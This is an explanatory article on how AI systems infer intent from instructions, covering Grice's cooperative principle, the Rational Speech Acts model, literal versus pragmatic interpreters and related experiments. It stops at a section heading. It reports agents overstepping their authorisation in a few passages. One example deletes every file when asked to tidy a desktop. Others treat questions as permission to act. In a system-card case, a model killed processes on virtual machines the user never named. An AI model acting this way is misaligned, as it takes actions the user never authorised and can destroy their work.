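# When AI systems read too much into instructions: over-interpretation and wrong models of the speaker

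## How an interpreter infers more than the words say

People rarely spell out everything they want, so whoever carries out a request has to work out the rest. Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies what a speaker means on a particular occasion, beyond what the words themselves mean. An AI system that takes instructions in ordinary English is also an interpreter. It infers what a person intends partly from the words and partly from a speaker model, which is an assumption about how that person chooses words given what they want and know. If that assumption is wrong, the speaker model is misspecified, and the interpreter can infer meanings that nobody intended. As early as about 1970, Warren Teitelman built a "Do What I Mean" facility for Lisp programmers, which corrected their apparent slips by guessing the intended command.

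An assistant told to "clean up my desktop" could line up the icons and leave forty old installers in place, which follows the words but does little of what the user wanted. It could also delete every file, which the user never authorized. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, lists this deletion as an example of misunderstanding a task. Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), names both errors and calls for the company's model to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one is too literal. A user who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want the content changed, so changing it would be too liberal.

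Over-interpretation means drawing a stronger conclusion about a speaker's intent than their way of choosing words supports. Under-interpretation means missing or ignoring a conclusion about intent that the words and context do support. Both terms describe the inference, not what the interpreter then does. For instance, a very literal interpreter could also have emptied the desktop, since an empty desktop is clean.

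The same inference can be right in one setting and wrong in another. When someone at dinner asks "Can you pass the salt?", a neighbour passes it. The asker probably already knows that the neighbour can pass the salt, as the textbook chapter *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* explains, so the question would be pointless if it were only a question. But a customer who asks a shopping agent "Can this order still be cancelled?" may well not know the answer. The question makes sense as a request for information, and an agent that cancels the order has over-interpreted it. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for AI agents, includes a family of scenarios in which an agent makes this mistake by treating a feasibility question, a comparison or a request for a draft as authorisation to act.

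### The cooperative principle

The standard account of such inferences comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice observed that conversation is normally a joint effort, in which each party expects the other's contributions to suit the purpose of the exchange at that stage. He called this the cooperative principle and sorted the more specific expectations, or maxims, under four headings: give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), say only what you believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner). In one of his examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver concludes that it is, or at least may be, open. Grice called such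 a conclusion an implicature. He framed the maxims around the exchange of information and conceded that they would need widening to cover talk that directs other people's actions, as instructions do.

The passer-by never said that the garage was open. If he adds "though it may have closed by now", the driver drops that conclusion, but the passer-by hasn't contradicted himself. Grice called this cancelling an implicature. The inference assumes that the speaker is cooperating in the usual way, and a speaker can opt out of that, either explicitly or because the context makes it clear. The truth of the literal words doesn't depend on this assumption, so what someone says can be true while what they implicate is false. An interpreter should therefore be more willing to give up its inferences than the literal meaning. "Clean up my desktop" may suggest permission to throw away an obvious duplicate,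 but adding "but don't delete anything" cancels that suggestion without cancelling the request.

Grice also listed what a hearer needs to work out an implicature: the words, the cooperative principle, the context, background knowledge, and the fact (or supposed fact) that both parties have all of this and know or assume that they do. The last condition is hard to meet for a person and a machine that have just started talking. Grice noted that when a speaker gives more detail than the purpose requires, hearers may wrongly suppose that the extra detail has some particular point. He also allowed that several explanations, perhaps an endless number, might each reconcile the speaker's words with the assumption of cooperation. His account leaves open how sure the hearer should be of any one of them.

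### The Rational Speech Acts model

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman put numbers on this reasoning in 2012 with what became the Rational Speech Acts model, or RSA. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, build it up in three layers. At the bottom is a literal listener, L₀, who knows what words mean and nothing about why people choose them. For a message u and an object o that the speaker might be referring to:

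L₀(o | u) ∝ true(u, o) · P(o)

Here true(u, o) is 1 if the message is true of the object and 0 if it is false, and P(o) is the prior, or how likely the object was before anyone spoke. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each object's right-hand side by the total for all objects makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The next layer is a speaker, S₁, who wants L₀ to land on the right object and would also like to save effort:

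S₁(u | o) ∝ exp(α · (log L₀(o | u) − C(u)))

C(u) is the cost of the message, for instance its length. The rationality parameter α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best message. At α = 0, the speaker chooses at random among the true messages. At α = 1, if C(u) is zero for every message, the speaker uses each message in proportion to the chance that it will lead L₀ to the right object. As α grows without limit, the speaker always uses the best message. Scontras and colleagues show that, with a flat prior, the rule splits into three factors, for truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's Quality, Quantity and Manner. Raising α strengthens informativeness and economy but doesn't affect truth, so even a speaker with a low α says only true things in this model.

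At the top is the pragmatic listener, L₁, who hears a message and asks which object would have led S₁ to send it:

L₁(o | u) ∝ S₁(u | o) · P(o)

This is Bayes' rule, with a model of the speaker where a scientist would use a model of the measuring instrument. An AI system that stops at L₀ is a literal interpreter, and one that reasons like L₁ is a pragmatic interpreter. A literal speaker says something true without considering what the listener will infer from the wording, while a pragmatic speaker chooses words so that the listener will infer the right meaning.

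### A red square and a red triangle

*Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2025) explains the model with a game small enough to work through by hand. In a simplified version, a speaker must use one word to indicate either a red square or a red triangle, which are equally likely beforehand. The speaker can say "red" or "triangle" but cannot say "square", and says "red".

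"Red" is true of both objects, so L₀, which uses only word meaning, gives the square a probability of 1/2. Now suppose the speaker picks a true message at random. To indicate the square, the speaker has to say "red". To indicate the triangle, the speaker says "red" half the time and "triangle" the other half. The speaker is therefore twice as likely to say "red" when they mean the square, which raises the square's probability to 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

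A speaker with α = 1 and no word costs does a little better. "Triangle" leads L₀ to the triangle with certainty, and "red" does so half the time. When this speaker means the triangle, the two words therefore have weights 1 and 1/2, and the speaker says "red" one time in three. A listener who hears "red" then gives the square a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4. A perfectly rational speaker who meant the triangle would never say "red", so the listener would give the square a probability of 1. For any α, the chance that a speaker who means the triangle says "red" is 1/(1 + 2^α), which falls toward 0 as α grows.

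| How the interpreter thinks the speaker chooses | Chance of "red" from a speaker who means the triangle | Probability of the square |
|---|---|---|
| No speaker model, word meaning alone | none assumed | 1/2 |
| Any true message at random (α = 0) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| α = 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| α = 2 | 1/5 | 5/6 |
| α = 4 | 1/17 | 17/18 |
| Always the best message (α → ∞) | 0 | 1 |

Even a speaker who gives no thought to the listener supplies evidence, because someone who meant the triangle could have used another true word. This explains the step from 1/2 to 2/3, and it means that an interpreter that uses word meaning alone under-interprets every speaker in the table. (Studies of robots use "literal interpreter" for a machine that assumes a literal human, which would put it in the second row.) An interpreter unsure which kind of speaker it faces can also model the speaker as a blend of a random one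 and a perfect one, using a mixing weight, λ.

### Wrong confidence, right guess

Under every speaker model in the table, the square is the most likely answer, and only its probability differs. If the person picks true words at random, the correct probability is 2/3, and an interpreter that assumes a perfect speaker is certain of something that is false one time in three. That interpreter over-interprets, even though its best guess is still the square. If the person is perfectly careful, an interpreter that answers 2/3 under-interprets. A confidence of 3/4 is too high for the random speaker and too low for the careful one.

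The interpreter's exact confidence matters because an agent has to decide whether to act on its best guess. Suppose that acting on the right object scores 1, acting on the wrong one scores −4, and asking scores 0. Acting is then better than asking only when the agent's confidence is above 80%. An agent that assumes α = 1 is 75% confident and asks, while one that assumes α = 2 is 83% confident and acts. If the person was choosing true words at random, the second agent loses an average of 2/3 per request. A test that scored only best guesses would miss this difference, because both agents make the same guess. The opposite mistake, doubting a careful speaker, leads to an unnecessary question in this example. Later work tries to establish whether caution is the safer default in general.

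When people talk to each other, they often notice misplaced confidence quickly. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites research in which speakers start to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. He contrasts this with a hypothetical head of state who asks an AI assistant to draft a letter to a defence ministry. The head of state doesn't say whether the action sought is preparatory or executive, because the answer seems obvious to them. The assistant chooses the more consequential reading, and nothing in the exchange shows that it made a choice.

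When the prior is lopsided, the best guess can depend on which speaker the interpreter assumes. If the triangle is 70% likely before anyone speaks, an interpreter that hears "red" and assumes a random speaker gives the square 46% and picks the triangle, while one that assumes α = 1 gives the square 56% and picks the square. If the triangle is 80% likely, "red" raises the square from 20% to 43% under α = 1, and the triangle is still the best guess. Scontras and colleagues draw attention to cases like the second, where a listener makes the pragmatic inference correctly but still believes the interpretation that the inference counts against.

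### Three kinds of failure

The calculation is only as good as its inputs, and the rest of the subject falls under three kinds of failure. One is a wrong assumption about the speaker's skill, knowledge or goals. Skill is α, and the effect of getting it wrong was clear in the game. On goals and knowledge, Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2014), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, begin with a model in which speaker and listener both want the listener's beliefs to match the speaker's, and both assume that the speaker knows the facts. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, gives the example "Alex ate some of the cookies", where there were four cookies. By word meaning alone, the chance that Alex ate all four is 25%. For a pragmatic listener with α = 1 it falls to about 6%, because a speaker who knew that Alex had eaten all four would usually have said "all". If the speaker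 had looked at only two of the cookies, the listener would not have this reason to lower the estimate.

People who instruct machines are often in that speaker's position. In *BASIS* (2026), an evaluation of language-model agents, about 47% of user instructions were incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task, and the agents recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. An interpreter can misjudge what a speaker knows just by trusting a false premise, without elaborate reasoning about word choice.

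An interpreter can also go wrong by reading meaning into omissions. The pragmatic listener learns from what the speaker didn't say, so it needs a list of alternatives, the other things it believes the speaker could have said. If "square" is made available in the red-square game, the two objects become symmetrical, and "red" gives the square a probability of 1/2 under every value of α, provided the words cost the same. An interpreter that wrongly believed "square" to be unavailable would have no basis for its 3/4, or its certainty. Bergen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general theory of alternatives and choose the set case by case. That is possible in a model with two shapes, but not for a deployed assistant. Grice's example of a telling silence is a reference for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and attendance. The reader concludes that the candidate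 is no good at philosophy. Grice could rule out ignorance, since the referee had taught the candidate, but the letter would read the same if the referee had merely forgotten a paragraph.

The remaining kind is overriding explicit wording, which basic RSA can't produce. The literal listener assigns zero probability to any object that doesn't fit the literal message, and so the pragmatic listener does too. *(RSA)^2* (2025) proves this for the framework in general. This is too strict for irony, where the speaker means something other than the literal content, so the paper adds explicit reasoning about the rhetorical strategy a speaker may be using. A model that can set literal meaning aside then needs some account of when to do so.

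Agents built on language models don't compute these formulas and have no such guaranteed zero. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* (2026), a report on pre-deployment safety work, reports that in agentic coding tasks GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more readily than GPT-5.5, though at low absolute rates. In one case, a user had authorised it to delete three named virtual machines. The model couldn't find those names where it looked, so it substituted three others without asking and killed the processes running on them. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be gone.

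## Choosing a default: assume a literal or a pragmatic speaker

An interpreter has no record of how a new speaker uses words, so its designer has to choose a speaker model for it to start from. Much of the evidence about this choice comes from robots that learn tasks by watching people, because a demonstration, like a sentence, can be literal or pragmatic. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. Someone making dinner works as efficiently as they can, but someone teaching a complete beginner might make a point of washing their hands thoroughly after touching the raw meat, so that the beginner learns to keep it away from other food. A literal robot assumes the person is just doing the task, while a pragmatic robot assumes the person is showing it how. The pragmatic robot can learn more from the careful teacher, but it may also infer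 an unintended lesson from a cook who washed their hands only because they were sticky.

In 2019 two computer scientists concluded that a robot that can't tell whether its human is literal or pragmatic is safer assuming a literal one. They offered a proof and an experiment. The proof is sound but covers only the worst case. The experiment supported the literal assumption more strongly, though they could only partly explain why.

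### Four pairings and their order

The two researchers treated the exchange as a common-payoff game, in which the human and the robot receive the same score. Only the human knows the objective, so the robot has to infer it. U(H, R) is the average score when a human who behaves like H works with a robot that interprets like R.

The definitions build on one another. H₀ is the literal human, who acts without considering what the robot will infer. R₀, the literal robot, is a best response to H₀, which means that no other robot scores higher with that human. H₁ is the pragmatic human, who adapts to R₀. This only has to be an improving response: H₁ must score at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, but needn't have found the best possible way to teach. R₁, the pragmatic robot, is a best response to H₁. The four scores then fall in a fixed order:

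U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. R₁ is a best response to H₁, so R₀ can't do better with H₁.
2. H₁ is an improving response to R₀, so H₀ can't do better with R₀.
3. R₀ is a best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better with H₀.

Either robot can be wrong about its human, but a literal robot with a pragmatic human ranks second, while a pragmatic robot with a literal human ranks last. The literal robot still benefits because the pragmatic human shaped their behaviour for a literal robot. The pragmatic robot looks for signals in behaviour that the human didn't mean as signals.

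In the red-square game, an agent again scores 1 for acting on the right object, −4 for acting on the wrong one and 0 for asking. An agent that assumes a literal speaker, who picks true words at random, responds to "red" by asking, while one that assumes a perfectly careful speaker takes the square immediately. The table gives the average scores over both objects, next to invented payoffs that are easier to calculate with.

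| Pairing | Red-square game | Invented payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic human, pragmatic interpreter | 1 | 10 |
| Pragmatic human, literal interpreter | 1/2 | 7 |
| Literal human, literal interpreter | 1/4 | 6 |
| Literal human, pragmatic interpreter | −1/4 | 3 |

The score in the bottom row of the game is negative because a literal speaker who wants the triangle says "red" half the time, and the agent then takes the square.

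### Worst case and average case

For a designer who cares only about the worst outcome, the ranking is enough to favor the literal interpreter. Both interpreters do worst with a literal human, and in that case the pragmatic interpreter scores no higher than the literal one and usually lower.

The average, however, depends on the proportion p of people who are pragmatic. With the invented payoffs, the literal interpreter averages 7p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + p, and the pragmatic interpreter averages 10p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 7p. The literal interpreter has the higher average only when p is below 1/2. If four people in five are pragmatic, the literal interpreter averages 6.8 and the pragmatic interpreter averages 8.6.

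Let L = U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁) be what the pragmatic assumption loses with literal people, and let G = U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀) be what it gains with pragmatic people. In general, the pragmatic interpreter has the better average when p exceeds L/(L + G). The ranking guarantees only that neither L nor G is negative, so this threshold can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the proof doesn't determine where it lies for a given task.

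The threshold depends heavily on the penalty for a wrong action. In the red-square game, L and G are both 1/2, so the threshold is 1/2 again. If a wrong action loses w points instead of 4, and w is at least 2, the threshold becomes (w − 2)/w. With a penalty of 20 points, more than nine in ten speakers would have to be pragmatic before assuming a pragmatic speaker became the better default. An agent that deletes files is in a similar position, but one that suggests synonyms probably isn't, since the user can ignore a bad suggestion.

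### When nobody can correct a literal robot

U averages over objectives as well as over people's choices, so an interpreter with a good average can still be useless to everyone who has one particular objective. The strongest theoretical case for the pragmatic default starts from this problem. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns placing blocks and have so far made a stack of two. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

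The person puts a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone building the wide shape had to do this, while someone building the tall shape could equally well have started with the top. The side placement plays the same role as "red" in the red-square game. If the robot's prior probability for the wide shape is b, its new probability is 2b/(1 + b). When b is 0.3, the new probability is 46%, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had started with the top, the robot would have been certain of the tall shape and completed it. Whenever b is below 1/3, someone who wants the wide shape has no move that will get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the limit on the robot's belief an inference ceiling, because assuming a more rational human doesn't raise it.

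A pragmatic robot assumes that the person has thought about how a literal robot would respond. Someone who wanted the tall shape would start with the top, because that is unambiguous and carries no penalty. So a block at the side must mean the wide shape, however unlikely that shape was beforehand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy in any game where each goal has its own signal and sending a signal carries no penalty.

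The conditions are demanding. The person has to imagine a robot that sometimes acts against its own best guess, since otherwise both first moves would fail someone who wants the wide shape. The robot also only approaches certainty as the person's choices become perfectly rational. When b is below 1/3, the precision the person needs grows exponentially with how reliably the imagined robot follows its beliefs. No human participant has yet played the game.

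The 2019 ranking holds here too. With b at 0.3 and people who place blocks without thinking about the robot, the literal robot completes the right shape 70% of the time and the pragmatic robot 65%. With pragmatic people, the literal robot stays at 70% and the pragmatic robot rises to 100%. The pragmatic robot therefore does better on average if more than 1/7 of people are pragmatic. The literal robot reaches 70% by completing every request for the tall shape and none for the wide one.

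Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots respond better to people's cues even when the robots are wrong about whether people mean to teach. In their example, this is true for people who want the wide shape. Someone who wants the tall shape but starts at the side is worse off with the pragmatic robot, which will build the wrong shape. But that person can learn to start with the top, whereas nothing they could learn would help with the literal robot. How much this advantage matters depends on whether people use the system often enough to find out what works, and on whether the first mistake can be undone.

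### Would-be teachers on a grid

For their experiment, the two researchers reused demonstrations from a study by Ho and colleagues. Sixty people moved across a small grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of the three colours (orange, purple and cyan) could be safe or dangerous, which makes eight possible reward functions. Stepping on a dangerous tile lost two points. The participants knew which colours were safe. Some earned points only for doing the task, while others also earned a bonus based on how well someone who had watched them would do on a different grid.

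By contrast, the second group walked over several safe colours on the way, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and went back and forth across boundaries between safe colours. On average they revisited a tile 1.38 times, against 0.10 for those who were just doing the task. Ho and colleagues also gave both sets of demonstrations to a standard learning algorithm that assumes the human is only doing the task, and it recovered the reward functions better from the people who were showing. So the second inequality in the ranking, that a literal interpreter gains when the human tries to teach, held for real people. Teaching doesn't seem to have hurt their performance much, since the two groups won about the same number of points.

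The 2019 experiment compared two robots on these demonstrations. Each started with equal belief in all eight reward functions, updated after every move by Bayes' rule, and finally guessed the most probable one. The literal robot assumed a human who tends to choose the moves that earn the most, with some noise. The pragmatic robot assumed a human who adds a teaching bonus to each move's reward:

r′ = r + κ · (increase in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function)

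The parameter κ sets how much the human cares about teaching.

As the theory predicts, the literal robot was significantly more accurate with would-be teachers than the pragmatic robot was with people who were just doing the task. Unexpectedly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one when both were paired with would-be teachers. That difference was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude only that the literal robot did at least as well. But if the difference is real, G is negative and no proportion of would-be teachers would justify the pragmatic default.

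This doesn't contradict the theorem. The pragmatic robot was designed around simulated teachers and did beat the literal robot with them, but actual teachers behaved differently. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the participants who were just doing the task, while the pragmatic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were trying to teach. The other 30% behaved more like people with no learner, even though their pay depended on a learner's success.

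The researchers then simulated a group in which 70% of people taught. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They also simulated people who switch between teaching and doing from one move to the next. When everyone taught on half their moves, the pragmatic robot was right 97% of the time. When each simulated person instead had the teaching rate that best fitted one of the real participants, it was right 90% of the time. Modelling everyone as an average speaker can therefore hide much of the loss of accuracy caused by individual differences.

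However, 90% would still have been enough to beat the literal robot, so the mixture explains only part of the pragmatic robot's failure. The rest must come from other ways people depart from the model, which the researchers did not identify. This also limits the threshold calculation. A designer who measured p at 0.7, took L and G from simulations and chose the pragmatic robot could still have been wrong, because the people on the grid matched neither H₀ nor H₁.

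Giving the pragmatic robot a mixing weight, so that it expects some literal moves, did not help it infer would-be teachers' reward functions more accurately. The mixed model was still far better at predicting what those teachers did, and even 1% of one model mixed into the other improved predictions greatly.

### Why better predictions can give worse inferences

The researchers distinguish two ways to score a speaker model m on a set of people whose goals are known. Predictive likelihood is the probability that the model gives to what people did, given their goals. Inferential likelihood is the probability that an interpreter using the model gives to their goals, given what they did. For data x₁ to xₙ and goals θ₁ to θₙ:

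Predictive likelihood = ∏ m(xᵢ | θᵢ)

Inferential likelihood = ∏ [ m(xᵢ | θᵢ) · P(θᵢ) / Σ_θ m(xᵢ | θ) · P(θ) ]

They use nine observations to prove that the first can go up while the second goes down. People have one of two goals, A or B, and send one of three messages, a, b or c. Before seeing a message, the interpreter considers both goals equally likely.

| | Message a | Message b | Message c |
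|---|---|---|---|
| Observed from people with goal A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Observed from people with goal B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| First model, goal A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| First model, goal B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second model, goal A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Second model, goal B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model's predictive likelihood is (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, or about 0.0033, which is four times the second model's (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008. For inference, only message b distinguishes the models, because the other two messages identify the goal under both. Message b occurs three times. The first model gives each possible goal a probability of 1/2 each time, so it scores (1/2)³, or 0.125. The second gives goal B a probability of 2/3, and the goal is B in two of the three cases, so it scores slightly higher, at (2/3)²(1/3), or about 0.148.

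The first model does worse here, even though it matches the observed frequencies exactly, because the interpreter's prior is wrong. Six of the nine observations come from people with goal B, but the interpreter starts from an even split. The second model's error about goal B offsets this. If the interpreter starts with 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, the first model also scores 0.148. The example therefore proves that the two measures can disagree, but it relies on two errors canceling. This is unlikely to have happened on the grid, where people demonstrated all eight reward functions and the robots assigned equal probability to each.

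The two measures can also disagree when the prior is right. Suppose that people want one of two things equally often, that 90% of them say "please" whichever they want, and that 80% choose the word that fits what they want. One model has the right rate for "please" but treats the choice of word as random. Another has the right rate for the word but treats "please" as random. The first predicts messages better, giving a typical message a probability of about 0.36 (the geometric mean), against 0.30 for the second. But it identifies the goal correctly only half the time, compared with 80% for the second. This happens because inference depends only on how behaviour differs between goals, while a model can predict well mostly by capturing habits that are the same for every goal.

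A designer could instead fit a speaker model directly to inferential likelihood. According to the 2019 paper, this is harder because each observation requires summing over every goal the person might have had. At a minimum, a speaker model that predicts transcripts well should still be tested on people whose goals are known.

### How much error a speaker model can bear

If every speaker model is somewhat wrong, it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in what the system infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that they do in some cases and can lead to large errors in others. They measure the model's error as its KL divergence from the real person's behaviour, which is large when people often do things to which the model assigns very low probability.

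The bad result concerns tasks with continuous actions. For any speaker model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model and who would most probably have produced exactly those demonstrations, but whose goals the robot misjudges. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible value. The construction is artificial. In one version, the person behaves just as the model predicts, except that under a tiny range of goals they favour the one action in the data by a factor of a billion. A linguistic equivalent would be a user with a private code phrase. The phrase hardly affects how well the model predicts the user overall, but an interpreter that doesn't know the code will misread it completely.

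The good result excludes such cases by assuming that behaviour changes smoothly with goals. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as the reward changes in some direction, it must not become attractive again further along. Technically, the log-probability of each action must be strongly concave in the reward parameters, with a constant c > 0. Hong and colleagues then show that

expected squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence

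Their experiments fit the hopeful version. In simulated gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, errors grew in step with the divergence when demonstrators were short-sighted or misjudged the physics. Hong and colleagues also pooled landings by ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. They trained a program to imitate these people and treated the program as the true human. The robot's estimate of where the people had been trying to land improved as its model of the human moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

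This is consistent with the grid, where a more predictive model brought no improvement. A bound limits how large the error can be, but a closer model can still have a larger actual error than a more distant one if both are under their bounds. The Lunar Lander test also moved the model in a straight line towards the truth, which a designer who doesn't know the truth can't do. And pooling ten people into one imitation removes the differences between individuals that were so harmful in the 2019 simulations.

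The divergence suggests why the two defaults are unequal. Suppose a speaker in the red-square game means the triangle. If the speaker is perfectly careful and the model assumes random true words, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. If the speaker picks true words at random and the model assumes perfect care, the divergence is infinite, because the speaker says "red" half the time and the model gives that word zero probability. A pragmatic model with a moderate rationality parameter, or with some weight on a literal speaker, keeps the divergence finite. This is a good reason for a designer who chooses the pragmatic default never to use its extreme form.

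A literal model can also do harm. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness or an illusion of control. A robot that modelled them as rational apart from random noise, as the literal robot on the grid did, sometimes ended up further from the truth than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. A robot that modelled the right kind of bias but got the amount wrong still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

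A biased person could be more informative than a rational one if the robot's model of them is fully correct. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a far-sighted driver stays in lane whether or not they like speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake. A robot that knows the driver is short-sighted can learn from this that they like speed, which the far-sighted driver's behaviour would never reveal. A richer speaker model can therefore help, but the 2019 result shows how easily a designer can miss this benefit.

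### From demonstrations to commands

The ranking applies to any common-payoff game, so in principle it covers spoken and written instructions. The experimental result is harder to transfer. Someone crossing a grid has their own reasons for every move, and the moves are evidence about the reward even if no one is watching. A command's only purpose is to be understood, so people who give commands are more likely to be choosing their signals for a listener than people who are just doing a task. This raises p and favours the pragmatic default. But the would-be teachers also wanted their learners to understand, and many still didn't behave as the pragmatic model predicted.

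The proof also has a technical gap. A literal interpreter that uses word meaning alone, as in much work on language, may not be a best response to any speaker. If it isn't, the third line of the proof fails, and a pragmatic interpreter may lose nothing even when the speaker is less sophisticated than it assumes.

*Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) simulates a word game in which a speaker uses one or two words for colour and shape to pick out one of five images. The simpler of two speakers chooses words for a listener who relies on word meaning alone. The more sophisticated speaker expects a pragmatic listener and so uses fewer words. The listeners had learned the vocabulary imperfectly from examples. With the sophisticated speaker, the pragmatic listener was right 81.2% of the time and the literal one 80.5%, a small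 but statistically significant gain. With the simpler speaker, the figures were 85.6% and 85.5%, so assuming too much sophistication did not reduce accuracy. Both listeners gained far more from a speaker who used more words than from any change in their own reasoning.

The listener's assumption about the speaker mattered more while the listener was still learning what words meant. Learners that modelled a pragmatic speaker throughout training reached 84.8% after learning from the simpler speaker and 83.2% after learning from the sophisticated one. Learners that used word meaning alone reached 80.7% and 79.1%. Naszádi and colleagues conclude that a learner needs to reason about the speaker if the speaker produced the training data pragmatically, as people presumably do. However, the game has eleven words, and its speakers follow the same equations that the pragmatic listener uses to model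 them, so they can't depart from that model in the unknown ways that hurt the pragmatic robot on the grid.

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly with commands. A language model follows typed instructions to build structures from coloured blocks, and some instructions leave out a colour or a number. The natural inference is that the missing detail matches whatever the model has just built. Pragmatic Pia leaves out a detail only when this inference is correct. Literal Lisa leaves details out carelessly, and the inference is wrong for eight of her twelve incomplete instructions. The details that either speaker does give are always reliable. The model gains 10 points for a correct structure and loses 10 for a wrong one. It can also ask a question, but loses 5 points for doing so.

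These rules are enough to calculate the scores for the four pairings, assuming the model otherwise builds without mistakes. On incomplete instructions, a builder that always makes the inference averages 10 points with Pia and −3.3 with Lisa. A builder that uses only the literal content, and therefore always asks, averages 5 with either. The scores fall in the same order as the 2019 ranking. Asking every time is better unless more than 62.5% of incomplete instructions come from someone like Pia. That threshold depends on how many points are deducted for a question. It would be 92.5% with a 1-point deduction and 25% with a 10-point deduction.

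Bila and colleagues tested three models released in 2025. When the models could not ask questions, all three made the inference by default: GPT-5.1 for 98% of Pia's incomplete instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 for 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 88.8%. When they could ask, GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions and built 73.1% of structures correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about nearly every incomplete instruction from either speaker and reached 85.6%, while Claude Opus 4.5 asked about three-quarters of them and reached 89.4%. How often a model infers when it cannot ask is therefore a poor guide to whether it will ask when it can.

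Each speaker gives half of the incomplete instructions in this game, so p is below the threshold. Always asking would earn an average of 5 points on these instructions, and always inferring would earn 3.3. A builder that made the inference for Pia's instructions and asked about Lisa's would earn 7.5, more than any fixed default.

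## Adjusting to how carefully a particular speaker chooses words

To treat Pia and Lisa differently, a builder in the block game would have to learn which of them chose words carefully. It would also need a speaker model that it could adjust for each of them. The simplest candidate uses the mixing weight, λ, the probability that a speaker is pragmatic rather than literal.

People make this adjustment readily, but not in the way they should according to the mathematics. When they doubt that a speaker chose words with care, many stop reasoning about word choice and miss evidence that even a careless speaker provides. Language models from 2025 had a different weakness. None of the three in the main test asked a careless speaker many more questions, even though two became clearly less confident with that speaker.

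### The mixture formula

For the red-square game, where the speaker can say "red" or "triangle" but not "square", Mayn and colleagues represent a listener's uncertainty about the speaker by blending two of the speakers from the Rational Speech Acts model. S₁ always uses the best word, and S₀ picks any true word at random:

S(u | o) = λ · S₁(u | o) + (1 − λ) · S₀(u | o)

Someone who means the square has to say "red", whichever kind of speaker they are. Someone who means the triangle never says "red" if they are careful and says it half the time if they choose at random, so the blended probability is (1 − λ)/2. The two objects are equally likely beforehand, and Bayes' rule then gives

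P(square | "red") = 1 / [1 + (1 − λ)/2] = 2 / (3 − λ)

| Mixing weight λ | Probability of the square |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 |

It is easy to confuse the probability that the speaker is careless with the probability that the speaker means the triangle. When Mayn and colleagues ran the game with people, some participants gave the triangle the same probability they gave to the speaker not having thought it through, for instance 25%. By the formula, a 25% chance of a careless speaker (λ = 0.75) gives the triangle only an 11% chance. Hearing "red" raises the chance that the speaker is careless from 25% to 33%, because careless speakers say "red" more often. But a careless speaker who says "red" means the triangle only one time in three, and a third of 33% is 11%.

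The agent that loses 4 points for a wrong object must be more than 80% confident before it acts, which under the formula requires λ to be above 0.5. With a penalty of 20 points, λ has to be above 0.9. The same thresholds applied earlier to the proportion of pragmatic people in a population, so a designer can start λ at that proportion for a stranger and adjust it as evidence about the individual comes in.

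### An adult and a four-year-old

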